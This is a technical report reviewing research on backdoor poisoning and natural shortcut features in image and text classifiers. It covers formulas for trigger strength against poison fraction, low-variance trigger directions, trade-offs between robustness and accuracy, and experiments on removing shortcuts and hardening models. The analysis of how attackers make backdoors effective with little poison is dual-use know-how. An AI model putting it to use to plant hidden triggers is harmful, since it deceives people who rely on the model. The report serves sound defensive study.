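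Without poison, the trained classifier is the best possible one for this problem. Its clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its attack success rate is

$$\Phi(-S - \alpha T\rho)$$

With $S = 1.5$, clean accuracy is 93.3%. For a trigger with $\alpha T = 3$, the formula gives the following rates.

| Alignment $\rho$ | Attack success on an unpoisoned model |
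|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 6.7% |
| −0.5 | 50.0% |
| −1 | 93.3% |

The 6.7% at zero alignment is the classifier's ordinary error rate. In the last row, the trigger shifts the centre of the source class onto the centre of the target class, so the classifier assigns the target label to triggered examples as often as to real members of that class.

The alignment also determines whether the trigger uses a feature that predicts the label in clean data. The linear measurement that best detects the trigger, scaled to variance one within each class, averages $S\rho$ in the source class and $-S\rho$ in the target class. At $\rho = 0$, the measurement has the same distribution in both classes and predicts nothing, like the red square, so the trigger needs poisoning to work. If $\rho$ is negative, the measurement tends to be higher in the target class, and a strong enough trigger works on an unpoisoned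 model. Seddik and Seddik don't count this as a backdoor attack, but it matches the definition of a natural backdoor. Their theoretical model can't distinguish a shortcut from a core feature, because it has only one signal, $\mu$, and doesn't mark any part of it as incidental to the class.

### Why clean accuracy barely changes

Seddik and Seddik prove that, after poisoning, clean accuracy is

$$\Phi(S) + O(\pi^2)$$

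When the poison fraction $\pi$ is small, the change in clean accuracy shrinks at least as fast as $\pi^2$, so with a tenth of the poison the loss of accuracy should be about a hundredth as large. This is because the unpoisoned classifier has the highest possible accuracy, and a small shift in the weights has almost no effect near a maximum.

The accuracy of each class does change in proportion to $\pi$. The false labels make the classifier slightly more likely to predict the target class, so it misclassifies more source examples near the boundary and correctly classifies about as many target examples that it used to miss. With $S = 1.5$, $\rho = 0$ and $\pi = 1\%$, the source class loses about 0.28 percentage points of accuracy and the target class gains about the same amount. Average accuracy also hid larger differences between classes in *BadNets*, but there the target class lost accuracy,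 the opposite of what this model predicts.

The $O(\pi^2)$ result holds for any alignment, so the small loss of clean accuracy from carrying a backdoor doesn't show whether its trigger uses a predictive feature. However, preventing a model from using an aligned direction would remove part of its signal.

### How strong must the trigger be?

For triggers with $\rho = 0$, Seddik and Seddik compare a linear classifier with one that can learn a new feature. The linear classifier stands for "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features stay fixed and only the final weights adapt. Poisoning gives it a weight along the trigger direction that is proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered example moves a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, so its score shifts by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep the shift constant while using less poison, the attacker needs

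$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

The second classifier is a single neuron with a squared term:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The vector $u$ picks out a feature, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the neuron responds to its square. On clean data, training sets $\beta$ to zero. Poisoning makes it negative, with a size proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared feature of a triggered example also grows as $\alpha^2$, so the score shifts by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, and the attacker needs only

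$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

An attacker who cuts the poison fraction by a factor of 10,000 must make the trigger 100 times stronger against the linear classifier, but only 10 times stronger against the neuron.

The squared term also has little effect on clean examples. With $S = 1.5$, $\alpha T = 5$ and $\pi = 1\%$, $(u^\top x)^2$ is about 1 on an average clean example, and the squared term lowers the score by about 0.04. On a typical triggered example, $(u^\top x)^2$ is about 25, and the squared term lowers the score by about 0.9, which is enough to push most source examples across the boundary. The exact formulas give an attack success rate of about 68%, compared with 14% for the linear classifier. Both classifiers have a clean accuracy of about 93.2%, which is 0.1 percentage points below that of the unpoisoned classifier.

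Success never reaches 100% in either case. With very little poison, the ceiling is $\Phi((1+S^2)/S)$, or 98.5% at $S = 1.5$, however strong the trigger is. Learning a feature makes this ceiling easier to approach but doesn't raise it.

### How far does the theory reach?

Seddik and Seddik assume two classes with the same bell-shaped spread, unlimited training data and a squared-error penalty, and they choose $u$ in advance to be the best possible detector for the trigger. A weaker detector can be enough, though. For small $\pi$, the law with the smaller loss of clean accuracy applies once $u$'s overlap with the trigger exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is only 10% when the attacker poisons 0.01% of the source class. When they trained $u$ along with everything else, the overlap was between about 60% and 95% of the maximum.

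Their experiments support the two exponents, but the image test is weak evidence because it used artificial data. For three image collections, they estimated each class's mean and the shared covariance, then drew 10,000 artificial points from Gaussian distributions with those parameters. This tests the formulas on realistic parameters but provides little evidence about real photographs, whose distribution is not a pair of Gaussians. They also trained neural networks in a lazy regime and a feature-learning regime, and found that the feature-learning networks needed weaker triggers at every poison fraction tested.

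On the task of telling a handwritten 3 from an 8, the feature-learning model had a clean accuracy of 97% and the linear one 85%, whether the attacker had poisoned 1%, 2% or 5% of the source class. It fits the theory that accuracy stayed the same as poisoning increased, although the results don't include an unpoisoned model for comparison. But the theory doesn't account for the 12-point gap between the models, because it gives both the same clean accuracy, $\Phi(S)$, when there is no poison. The feature-learning model must have used something in the clean data that the theory leaves out.

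### Directions that clean data barely use

An attacker who can choose the trigger's direction wants the largest possible $T$ for a given visible change. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that $T$ is largest in directions where clean data vary least, although they write that it is large where the data already vary a lot. The separation measure behind Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger has the form $\alpha^2T^2/2$ in this notation, and it is largest in the same low-variance directions.

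Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different analysis, which holds the poison fraction fixed while the training set grows. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks as fast as the clean model's error on clean inputs. They bound the poisoned model's error by two terms. The first is the ordinary error of learning from limited data. The second, which more data doesn't reduce, depends on how much of the clean data lies far out in the trigger's direction, where the model could confuse clean and triggered examples. When each class has a bell-shaped distribution, the best trigger of a given length therefore points in the direction of lowest variance.

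They also work out how long the trigger must be. In a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, the share of clean data beyond a distance $s$ falls roughly as $e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}$. If the clean model's error falls as $n^{-\gamma}$ with $n$ training examples, the overlap has to fall at least as fast. Leaving out constants, this requires

$$s^2 \gtrsim \sigma^2 \ln n$$

The requirement grows slowly. Going from 50,000 examples to 5 million lengthens the necessary trigger by only about a fifth.

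If clean data don't vary in some direction, $\sigma$ is zero and any trigger in that direction succeeds, however faint. The corner pixels of the MNIST digits meet this condition because they are always dark. But when Wang and colleagues put a 2 × 2 patch in a corner of 5% of the images, the patch's brightness mattered a great deal.

| Patch brightness, out of 255 | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack accuracy | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack accuracy |
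|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

The theorem describes a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data, whereas a real network would need very large weights to respond to a brightness of 1. To a network that can't detect the patch, the poisoned pictures are equivalent to clean ones with wrong labels, which interfere with the ordinary task. That would explain why the faintest triggers coincided with the lowest clean accuracy, although a loss of more than ten points seems too large for 5% of wrong labels. Wang and colleagues list no unpoisoned network alongside these results, so something else in the training may have contributed.

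They also compared triggers pointing in five directions in a simulation with two classes in a plane and 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned. The trigger at right angles to the line between the class centres worked best. It beat the one pointing straight at the target class, even though only the latter used a feature that predicts the label in clean data. The best direction also had the lowest variance, which should make a trigger more effective according to the theory, so the simulation can't show whether the angle or the low variance made the difference.

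## Why might a model that avoids shortcuts lose clean accuracy?

Ignoring a feature that varies in clean data lowers accuracy if the feature carries information that the model can't get elsewhere. Even a redundant feature can help when training data are scarce, because it changes the model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A direction in which clean data barely vary makes a good trigger, and a model can usually ignore it with little loss of accuracy because it carries almost no information about ordinary labels. But a defender who doesn't know which feature to suppress may choose a method that also stops the model from learning rare cases.

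### When the feature carries information of its own

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and resistant to small changes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

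The first feature is strong, matching the label 95% of the time when $p = 0.95$. The others are weak because their mean, $\eta y$, is tiny compared with their spread. If $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

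Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. She can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that relies on it is right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy under this attack of at most

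$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier that gets 99% of clean inputs right gets at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack.

The factor of 19 comes from two kinds of input that look the same. If an attacker shifts down the weak features of a class +1 example whose strong feature is correct, it looks exactly like a clean class −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Examples with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so getting the rare clean cases right means failing on many more attacked ones. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

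This attacker chooses a direction for each input, whereas a backdoor uses one fixed rule, such as subtracting 0.06 from every weak feature. That rule makes a model that nobody poisoned label nearly all of class +1 as −1, so it is a natural backdoor. Resisting only this backdoor reduces clean accuracy by less than the theorem suggests. A classifier could answer −1 only when the strong feature and the average of the weak ones are both negative. Its clean accuracy is 97.4%, and the trigger succeeds about 5% of the time, by a calculation that Tsipras and colleagues do not make. The loss in clean accuracy is 2.4 points, compared with 4.9 for a classifier that ignores the weak features.

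The argument applies only to natural features that contain information the remaining features lack. If the strong feature were always right ($p = 1$), ignoring the weak ones would not reduce clean accuracy. The argument doesn't apply to triggers absent from clean data, such as the red square.

### Are real classes that close together?

In this artificial task the two classes overlap, and a small shift can make one look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are much further apart. For each training image in four datasets, they found the closest image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the size of the changes researchers usually allow an attacker to make. They also measured how adversarial training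 affected clean accuracy.

| Data set | Allowed change per pixel | Closest pair with different labels | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.51% | 99.48% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.85% | 91.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.81% | 83.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.47% | 90.33% |

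In every row, the distance between the closest pair is more than twice the allowed change. These distances exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

That matters because of a simple theorem. If any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate, and moving an input by less than $r$ never changes its label. The moved input is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification, and that the losses in the last column come from how people train networks.

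Some evidence supports that diagnosis. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, a much wider gap than after ordinary training. Adding dropout raised its test accuracy to 85.2%. On SVHN, combining dropout with a different robust training method brought clean accuracy to 95.2%, within 1.5 points of the best ordinarily trained network.

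The distances between classes are weaker evidence than they seem. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and two unrelated pictures will almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. Except for near-duplicates, the "classes" would probably still be well separated if the labels were shuffled at random, although nobody could learn to predict those labels. Building the theorem's classifier also requires knowing every possible member of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection precise with a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learning algorithm can reach perfect ordinary accuracy on any of these tasks, but that doesn't mean an algorithm can learn the robust classifier from the same data.

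The theorem covers only changes that are small at every pixel. That includes a backdoor trigger such as a faint checkerboard over the whole picture, but not a white patch on a dark corner, which changes some pixels by nearly 1, more than any distance in the table. It also doesn't cover replacing a meadow with a beach, which changes most of the picture. Whether a natural shortcut of that size carries information the model can't replace depends on the data and can't be determined from either theorem.

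### How much a model loses by ignoring an informative trigger

For linear classifiers, this question has an exact answer under the Gaussian model from Seddik and Seddik. The following calculation is original to this report. As before, $S$ is the signal strength, $\alpha T$ is the trigger size, and $\rho$ is the alignment between the signal and the trigger, which is negative when the trigger points towards the target class.

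A linear classifier with weights $w$ ignores the trigger direction $v$ if $w^\top v = 0$, because adding the trigger then leaves the score unchanged. Rescale the data so that each class has a variance of one in every direction. The class signal is now a vector of length $S$, and $\rho$ is the cosine of its angle with the trigger. A classifier that ignores the trigger can use only the part of the signal at right angles to it, which has length $S\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ by Pythagoras. Its best clean accuracy is therefore

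$$\Phi\left(S\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)$$

The table compares this accuracy with the trigger's success on an ordinary model trained without poisoned data, for $S = 2$ and $\alpha T = 10$.

| Alignment $\rho$ | Best clean accuracy if the model ignores the trigger | Loss, points | Attack success on an ordinary unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0 | 2.3% |
| −0.1 | 97.7% | less than 0.1 | 15.9% |
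| −0.3 | 97.2% | 0.5 | 84.1% |
| −0.5 | 95.8% | 1.9 | 99.9% |
| −0.7 | 92.3% | 5.4 | almost 100% |

At an alignment of −0.3, the trigger redirects 84% of inputs even without poisoning. Constraining the model to avoid this weakness lowers its clean accuracy by half a percentage point and cuts the trigger's success rate to 2.8%, the constrained model's ordinary error rate. So removing a serious vulnerability can reduce clean accuracy only slightly, even when the trigger uses a feature that predicts labels in clean data.

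This happens because the two effects grow at different rates. For small $\rho$, the accuracy lost is roughly proportional to $\rho^2$. The trigger pushes an input by an amount proportional to $\alpha T\rho$, and the attacker can make up for a small $\rho$ with a larger $\alpha$. A feature that barely helps with ordinary inputs, where its values stay within a normal range, can therefore dominate the model's answer when the attacker sets it to an extreme value.

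Ten standard deviations is extreme. With $\alpha T = 5$, the same trigger succeeds on only 31% of inputs. The defender also has to know the trigger's direction, and the accuracy losses add up if there are many directions to ignore. Suppose several trigger directions are at right angles to one another in the rescaled data, each with an alignment of −0.3. The best possible accuracy is 93.1% when the model ignores five of them and 73.6% when it ignores ten, although ignoring any one alone would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

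Avoiding a trigger that is absent from clean data doesn't reduce clean accuracy, as the first row shows. The other rows describe natural features and assume a linear classifier, unlimited training data, and the same bell-shaped spread for both classes.

### When a redundant feature helps

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that when there are fewer training examples than features, removing a feature can lower accuracy even if the model could work out everything it contains from other features. With unlimited data, removing such a feature shouldn't matter.

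Their smallest example is a regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. There are two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a shortcut $s$:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + a z_2$$

The target $y$ and the shortcut $s$ both depend only on the core features, so the shortcut adds no information. The training set has one example, with $z = (1, 0)$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in linear regression when it starts from zero.

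Without the shortcut, the model has to put a weight of 2 on $z_1$, and it leaves $z_2$ at zero because the example gives no reason to do otherwise. With the shortcut, it can split the work between $z_1$ and $s$, with a weight of 1 on each. That also fits the example, and the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. Substituting the formula for $s$ gives the two predictions:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{core}} = 2z_1, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{full}} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + a z_2$$

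The true weight on $z_2$ is 2. The core model uses 0 and the full model uses $a$, so removing the shortcut raises the error when $a$ is between 0 and 4. If $a = 1$, removal multiplies the squared error by four. If $a = -1$, the shortcut gives $z_2$ a weight with the wrong sign, and removal cuts the squared error from $9z_2^2$ to $4z_2^2$.

Relying on a shortcut amounts to guessing about cases missing from the training data. Suppose all the training pictures of cows show one breed. A shortcut would help the model recognize cows of other breeds only if it also appears with those breeds.

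The general condition has the same logic. Let $\theta$ hold the true weights of the target and $\beta$ those of the shortcut. Split each into a part within the directions that the training data cover and a part $\theta_\perp$ or $\beta_\perp$ in the directions they miss. Let $\Sigma$ describe how the core features vary in the test data, and let $w$ be the weight that the full model puts on the shortcut. The core model's mistake in the unseen directions is $\theta_\perp$, and the full model's is $\theta_\perp - w\beta_\perp$. Comparing the squared errors shows that removing the shortcut hurts exactly when

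$$w^2\, \beta_\perp^\top \Sigma\, \beta_\perp < 2w\, \beta_\perp^\top \Sigma\, \theta_\perp$$

In short, Khani and Liang's condition is that the shortcut and the target must be related in the same way in unseen directions as in seen ones, and the shortcut must not shift the model too much.

Since $\Sigma$ depends on the test data, the same removal can help one group of inputs and hurt another. Khani and Liang add a third core feature to show this, with true weights of (2, 2, 2) for the target and (1, 2, −2) for the shortcut. After the same kind of single training example, the full model gets the weight of $z_2$ exactly right and the weight of $z_3$ badly wrong (−2 instead of 2). Groups that differ mainly in $z_2$ lose from removal, and groups that differ mainly in $z_3$ gain. Writing $\Sigma_{ij}$ for the entries of $\Sigma$, removal helps overall when $\Sigma_{22} + 2\Sigma_{23} < 3\Sigma_{33}$.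 (The paper prints a different inequality here, which doesn't follow from its own general condition.)

Two common precautions don't rule out either outcome: checking that the shortcut and the target depend on different core features, and balancing the data so that the shortcut doesn't predict the target. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the shortcut equals 1 in both training examples, while the target is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The shortcut can't distinguish them, yet the full model gives it a weight of 1/3 because that makes the sum of squares smaller. A model can therefore depend on a feature that doesn't predict the target, which is another reason not to infer a shortcut from a working trigger.

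Removing one shortcut can also make a model depend more on another. When two shortcuts both equal 1 in the single training example, the model gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing the second raises the weight on the first to 1, so tampering with the first does more damage.

More data can reduce this loss of accuracy. With a second training example, $z = (0, 1)$, both models predict perfectly for any $a$. In Khani and Liang's experiments with neural networks, the gap between the models also shrank as the training set grew. If labels are expensive, unlabelled inputs can help. In robust self-training, the full model labels a large number of new inputs, and a model without access to $s$ learns to reproduce those labels from the core features. In the two-feature example, it learns $2z_1 + a z_2$, the same as the full model, but changing $s$ no longer affects its predictions. It also reproduces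 the full model's mistakes, so this method preserves accuracy only where the shortcut was a good predictor.

The argument applies to natural features. If a trigger never appears in clean training data, $s$ is zero in every example, so the smallest set of weights assigns it zero weight. Training on clean data therefore produces the same model with or without access to that feature.

### Rare cases

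All of this assumes that the defender knows which feature to remove. A defender who suspects a trigger but can't identify it might instead limit the influence of any small group of training examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why that could reduce accuracy even if the training set contains no poison.

A class such as "bird" covers many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. Feldman models each class as a mixture of such subpopulations and supposes that their frequencies have a long tail, so that most are individually rare but together make up a good share of the data. Many will appear in the training set exactly once. If the rest of the data give no clue to the label of such a picture, a model can get it right only by memorising the label. Feldman measures memorisation of example $i$ by comparing models trained with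 and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

Memorising is worthwhile if the model will meet the same subpopulation again. Let $q$ be the frequency of a subpopulation, drawn from the distribution of possible frequencies, and $n$ the number of training examples. A subpopulation that appeared once makes up, on average, this share of new data:

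$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2(1-q)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)^{n-1}]}$$

Feldman proves that a model's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of these single examples that the model gets wrong.

His numerical example uses 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 8,500 of the examples (17%) are the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A model that guesses among ten classes on these examples gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds $7{,}650 \times 0.47 / 50{,}000$, or about 7 percentage points, to an optimal error of about 15%.

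Training can't select only the useful pictures to memorise, because a picture that appears once in the training data might belong to a subpopulation that makes up one in 50,000 pictures, or to one so rare that it will never appear again. One appearance isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise both, outliers included. The same holds for a picture whose label might be wrong, as long as that label is still more likely to be right than any other.

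The loss in accuracy nearly vanishes if no subpopulation has a frequency close to $1/n$, because each one is then either common enough to learn without memorising or too rare to affect accuracy much. The loss also shrinks if the model can predict rare labels from the rest of the data, as a network trained on many dog breeds might do with a new one.

In the training set, a planted trigger can look much like a rare subpopulation, because both consist of a few examples that share an unusual feature and a label. The checkerboard and Narcissus attacks altered 20 and 25 pictures. A genuine group of 25 pictures in a training set of 50,000 should make up about 0.05% of the test data. A defence that stops the model from learning from any 25 examples would lose up to 0.05 percentage points of overall accuracy for each such group, and there may be many. Khaddaj and colleagues use Feldman's argument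 to explain the limits of one certified defence, which combines many models so that changing a fixed number of training examples provably can't alter the answer. Its accuracy stays competitive only if it guards against a limited number of poisoned examples.

Later studies support the theory in part. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang identified memorised examples in several image datasets, and that removing them from the training set reduced accuracy significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites its results as further support. The survey also notes that memorising can reduce performance when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples may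 also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the most direct test of limited memorisation. It compares transformers trained with and without a penalty that stops memorisation, on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer pictures than others. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose and sometimes didn't. Some backdoor attacks need well under 80 pictures, so a penalty this strong might block them, but the network would also fail to learn whole classes. However, the experiment included no backdoors, and a network may learn a simple pattern shared by 25 pictures more easily than a varied class of 80. Rare classes also made up a larger share of the test set than of the training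 set, because the test set kept its original make-up. The loss in accuracy would be smaller if both sets had the same proportions, as Feldman's theory assumes when measuring error.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model, so it gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when a model memorises less. Feldman quotes accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN with differential privacy, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without it. Private training usually adds random noise as well, so limited memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers found larger losses for less common subgroups, as the theory predicts, so accuracy on rare cases can fall sharply even when average accuracy drops only slightly.

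Feldman's argument applies both to triggers absent from clean data and to natural features, because the loss of clean accuracy depends on the defence method, not on what the trigger looks like.

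## What happens to accuracy when models are made to ignore natural shortcuts?

Recent papers disagree about how discouraging shortcuts usually affects accuracy on data from the same source as the training set. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) states that it often reduces this accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) states that methods that discourage shortcuts can improve it, though they may not remove the shortcut completely. Experiments support both claims. In most of them, clean accuracy changed by about two percentage points or less, but few of the methods stopped the model from using the shortcut altogether.

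### Depending on a feature without needing it

Many experiments on shortcuts don't measure the accuracy cost at all. They damage a feature at test time and record how far accuracy falls. Singla and Feizi did this by adding random noise $z$ to the parts of a picture $x$ that show the feature:

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The mask $m$ is close to 1 where the feature is and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Noise was used instead of the simpler option of painting those parts black because the networks hadn't trained on pictures with black patches. Accuracy on such pictures might have dropped because they looked unfamiliar, not because the feature was missing.

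The drake result comes from this test. Clean accuracy did not reveal it, since the network classified 95.4% of the untouched drake pictures correctly. One network labelled every clean picture of an ostrich or a triumphal arch correctly. With heavy noise on the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

A network can depend on a feature that it doesn't need. Suppose every drake picture in a collection shows both a green head and water, and no other picture shows either. If a network has learned only the water, its accuracy on drakes will fall by 100 points when noise hides the water at test time. A second network, trained on pictures without the water, could learn the head and still recognise every drake, with no loss of accuracy.

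*Noise or Signal* (2020) measured dependence on backgrounds more carefully. It compared accuracy on two sets of edited pictures, one where each object has a background from its own class and one where the background is random and so reveals nothing about the label. Both sets contain the same kind of editing flaws, so the accuracy gap between them reflects the background alone. The paper also found that networks can classify pictures accurately from the background alone, so backgrounds do predict labels. Neither result shows how much accuracy a network would lose by ignoring backgrounds, because the object in front may carry the same information. Measuring that loss requires training a network on pictures with uninformative backgrounds and testing it on ordinary ones.

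*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures with noise added outside the core regions, and used a method that steers the networks' attention towards those regions. Accuracy with noise on the spurious regions rose by 11.84% compared with ordinary training, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy with noise on the core regions fell significantly, so the networks relied less on backgrounds.

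This evidence suggests that making a network use backgrounds less doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. But the researchers wanted to show that the approach was feasible rather than reach the highest accuracy, so they left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of each picture. Adding noise is itself a form of augmentation, so it may have improved accuracy for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. A fully tuned network might gain less accuracy, or lose a little.

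### Earrings, paired digits and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested their theory about redundant features on three tasks. In each one, they compared a full model, which receives the shortcut, with a core model, which doesn't.

The first task was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing lipstick. The full model received the photograph and a tag saying whether the person is wearing earrings. The second task was to name the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits. The right digit came from the same class as the left 90% of the time, and the full model also received the right digit's label. The third task was to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia. The shortcuts were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", which the researchers replaced with a neutral token for the core model.

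The models were trained on only 1,000 labelled examples in the first two tasks and 500 in the third, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The last column of the table is for a core model that also learned from unlabelled examples, using the full model's answers as labels.

| Task | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
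| Paired digits | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The averages hide much larger changes within groups, as the lipstick task shows.

| Group | Share of test set | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
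| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Losses in the two groups where earrings predict the right answer lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, and gains in the other two groups raised it by 2.5, for a net loss of 1 point. Whether removing the tag helps or hurts accuracy therefore depends on the mix of groups in the test set. If all four groups were equally common, removing it would raise average accuracy by 4.3 points, from 73.3% for the full model to 77.6% for the core model.

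The full model was also easy to mislead. Its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7% when the researchers chose the worst possible earrings tag for each photograph. The core model doesn't receive the tag, so changing it can't affect that model's predictions.

However, a model can still use a feature when its tag is withheld. The earrings are still visible in the photographs the core model receives, and it may have learned to use them. The paired digits provide a check. The left digit is equally hard to read whether or not the right one matches it, so a model that ignored the right digit would be equally accurate on matching and non-matching pairs. The core model scored 94.8% on matching pairs and 64.1% on the others, so it was still relying heavily on the right digit. The loss of 0.6 points therefore reflects only the effect of withholding that digit's label.

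This also affects how to interpret the gains from self-training. On the paired digits, self-training brought average accuracy back to the full model's level, but accuracy on non-matching pairs fell from 64.1% to 56.7%. The model had apparently learned from the full model's answers to rely more on the right-hand digit, as Khani and Liang's theory predicts. The result on lipstick was better, since self-training recovered 0.7 of the lost point and accuracy in the earrings-only group stayed at 58.7%.

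In the toxic-comments task, the researchers did remove the feature from the input. Every comment they used contained at least one identity term, and after the replacement the model could no longer tell which. The 1.1-point drop is therefore better evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring a shortcut. The gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 on toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 on harmless ones. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments but fell by 40 on toxic ones. The full model had used the word as a sign of toxicity, which led it to misclassify many harmless comments but helped it identify toxic ones.

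Khani and Liang found two reasons why unlabelled data couldn't recover all the lost accuracy on this task. Some comments are toxic when they mention one group but not another, so the group's name carries information that the rest of the comment lacks. Some labels were also biased. Raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic, and a model that ignores the word "gay" will be marked wrong on that comment, so part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from no longer reproducing the raters' prejudice.

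The researchers also checked whether removing one shortcut increases reliance on another. They gave the lipstick model two tags, for hair colour and earrings, and then withheld hair colour. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%, and accuracy with the worst possible earrings tag fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. In the earrings-only group, it fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The model did come to depend more on earrings, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. (The paper's table calls the second tag "necklace", but the text says earrings and the figures match those of the earlier earrings model.)

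*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a related problem with removing a shortcut from a trained network. Weakening the shortcut feature improved accuracy for the worst-performing group only up to a point. Weakening it further made a different group, which had relied more on the feature, the least accurate.

### Hardening against natural triggers

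Tao and colleagues tried to remove natural backdoors from a CIFAR-10 model by hardening it. During retraining, a search program repeatedly finds triggers that fool the current model. The training procedure adds each one to pictures that keep their correct labels, so the model learns to give the right answer despite the trigger. The researchers hardened one copy of the model against small patches and another against filter-like changes to a picture's colours and style, then measured how well several kinds of trigger worked.

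| | Original model | Hardened against patches | Hardened against filter-like changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Success of a fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Success of a patch that varies with the picture | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Success of a photo filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Success of a "sunrise" colour style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
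| Success of half of another picture | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

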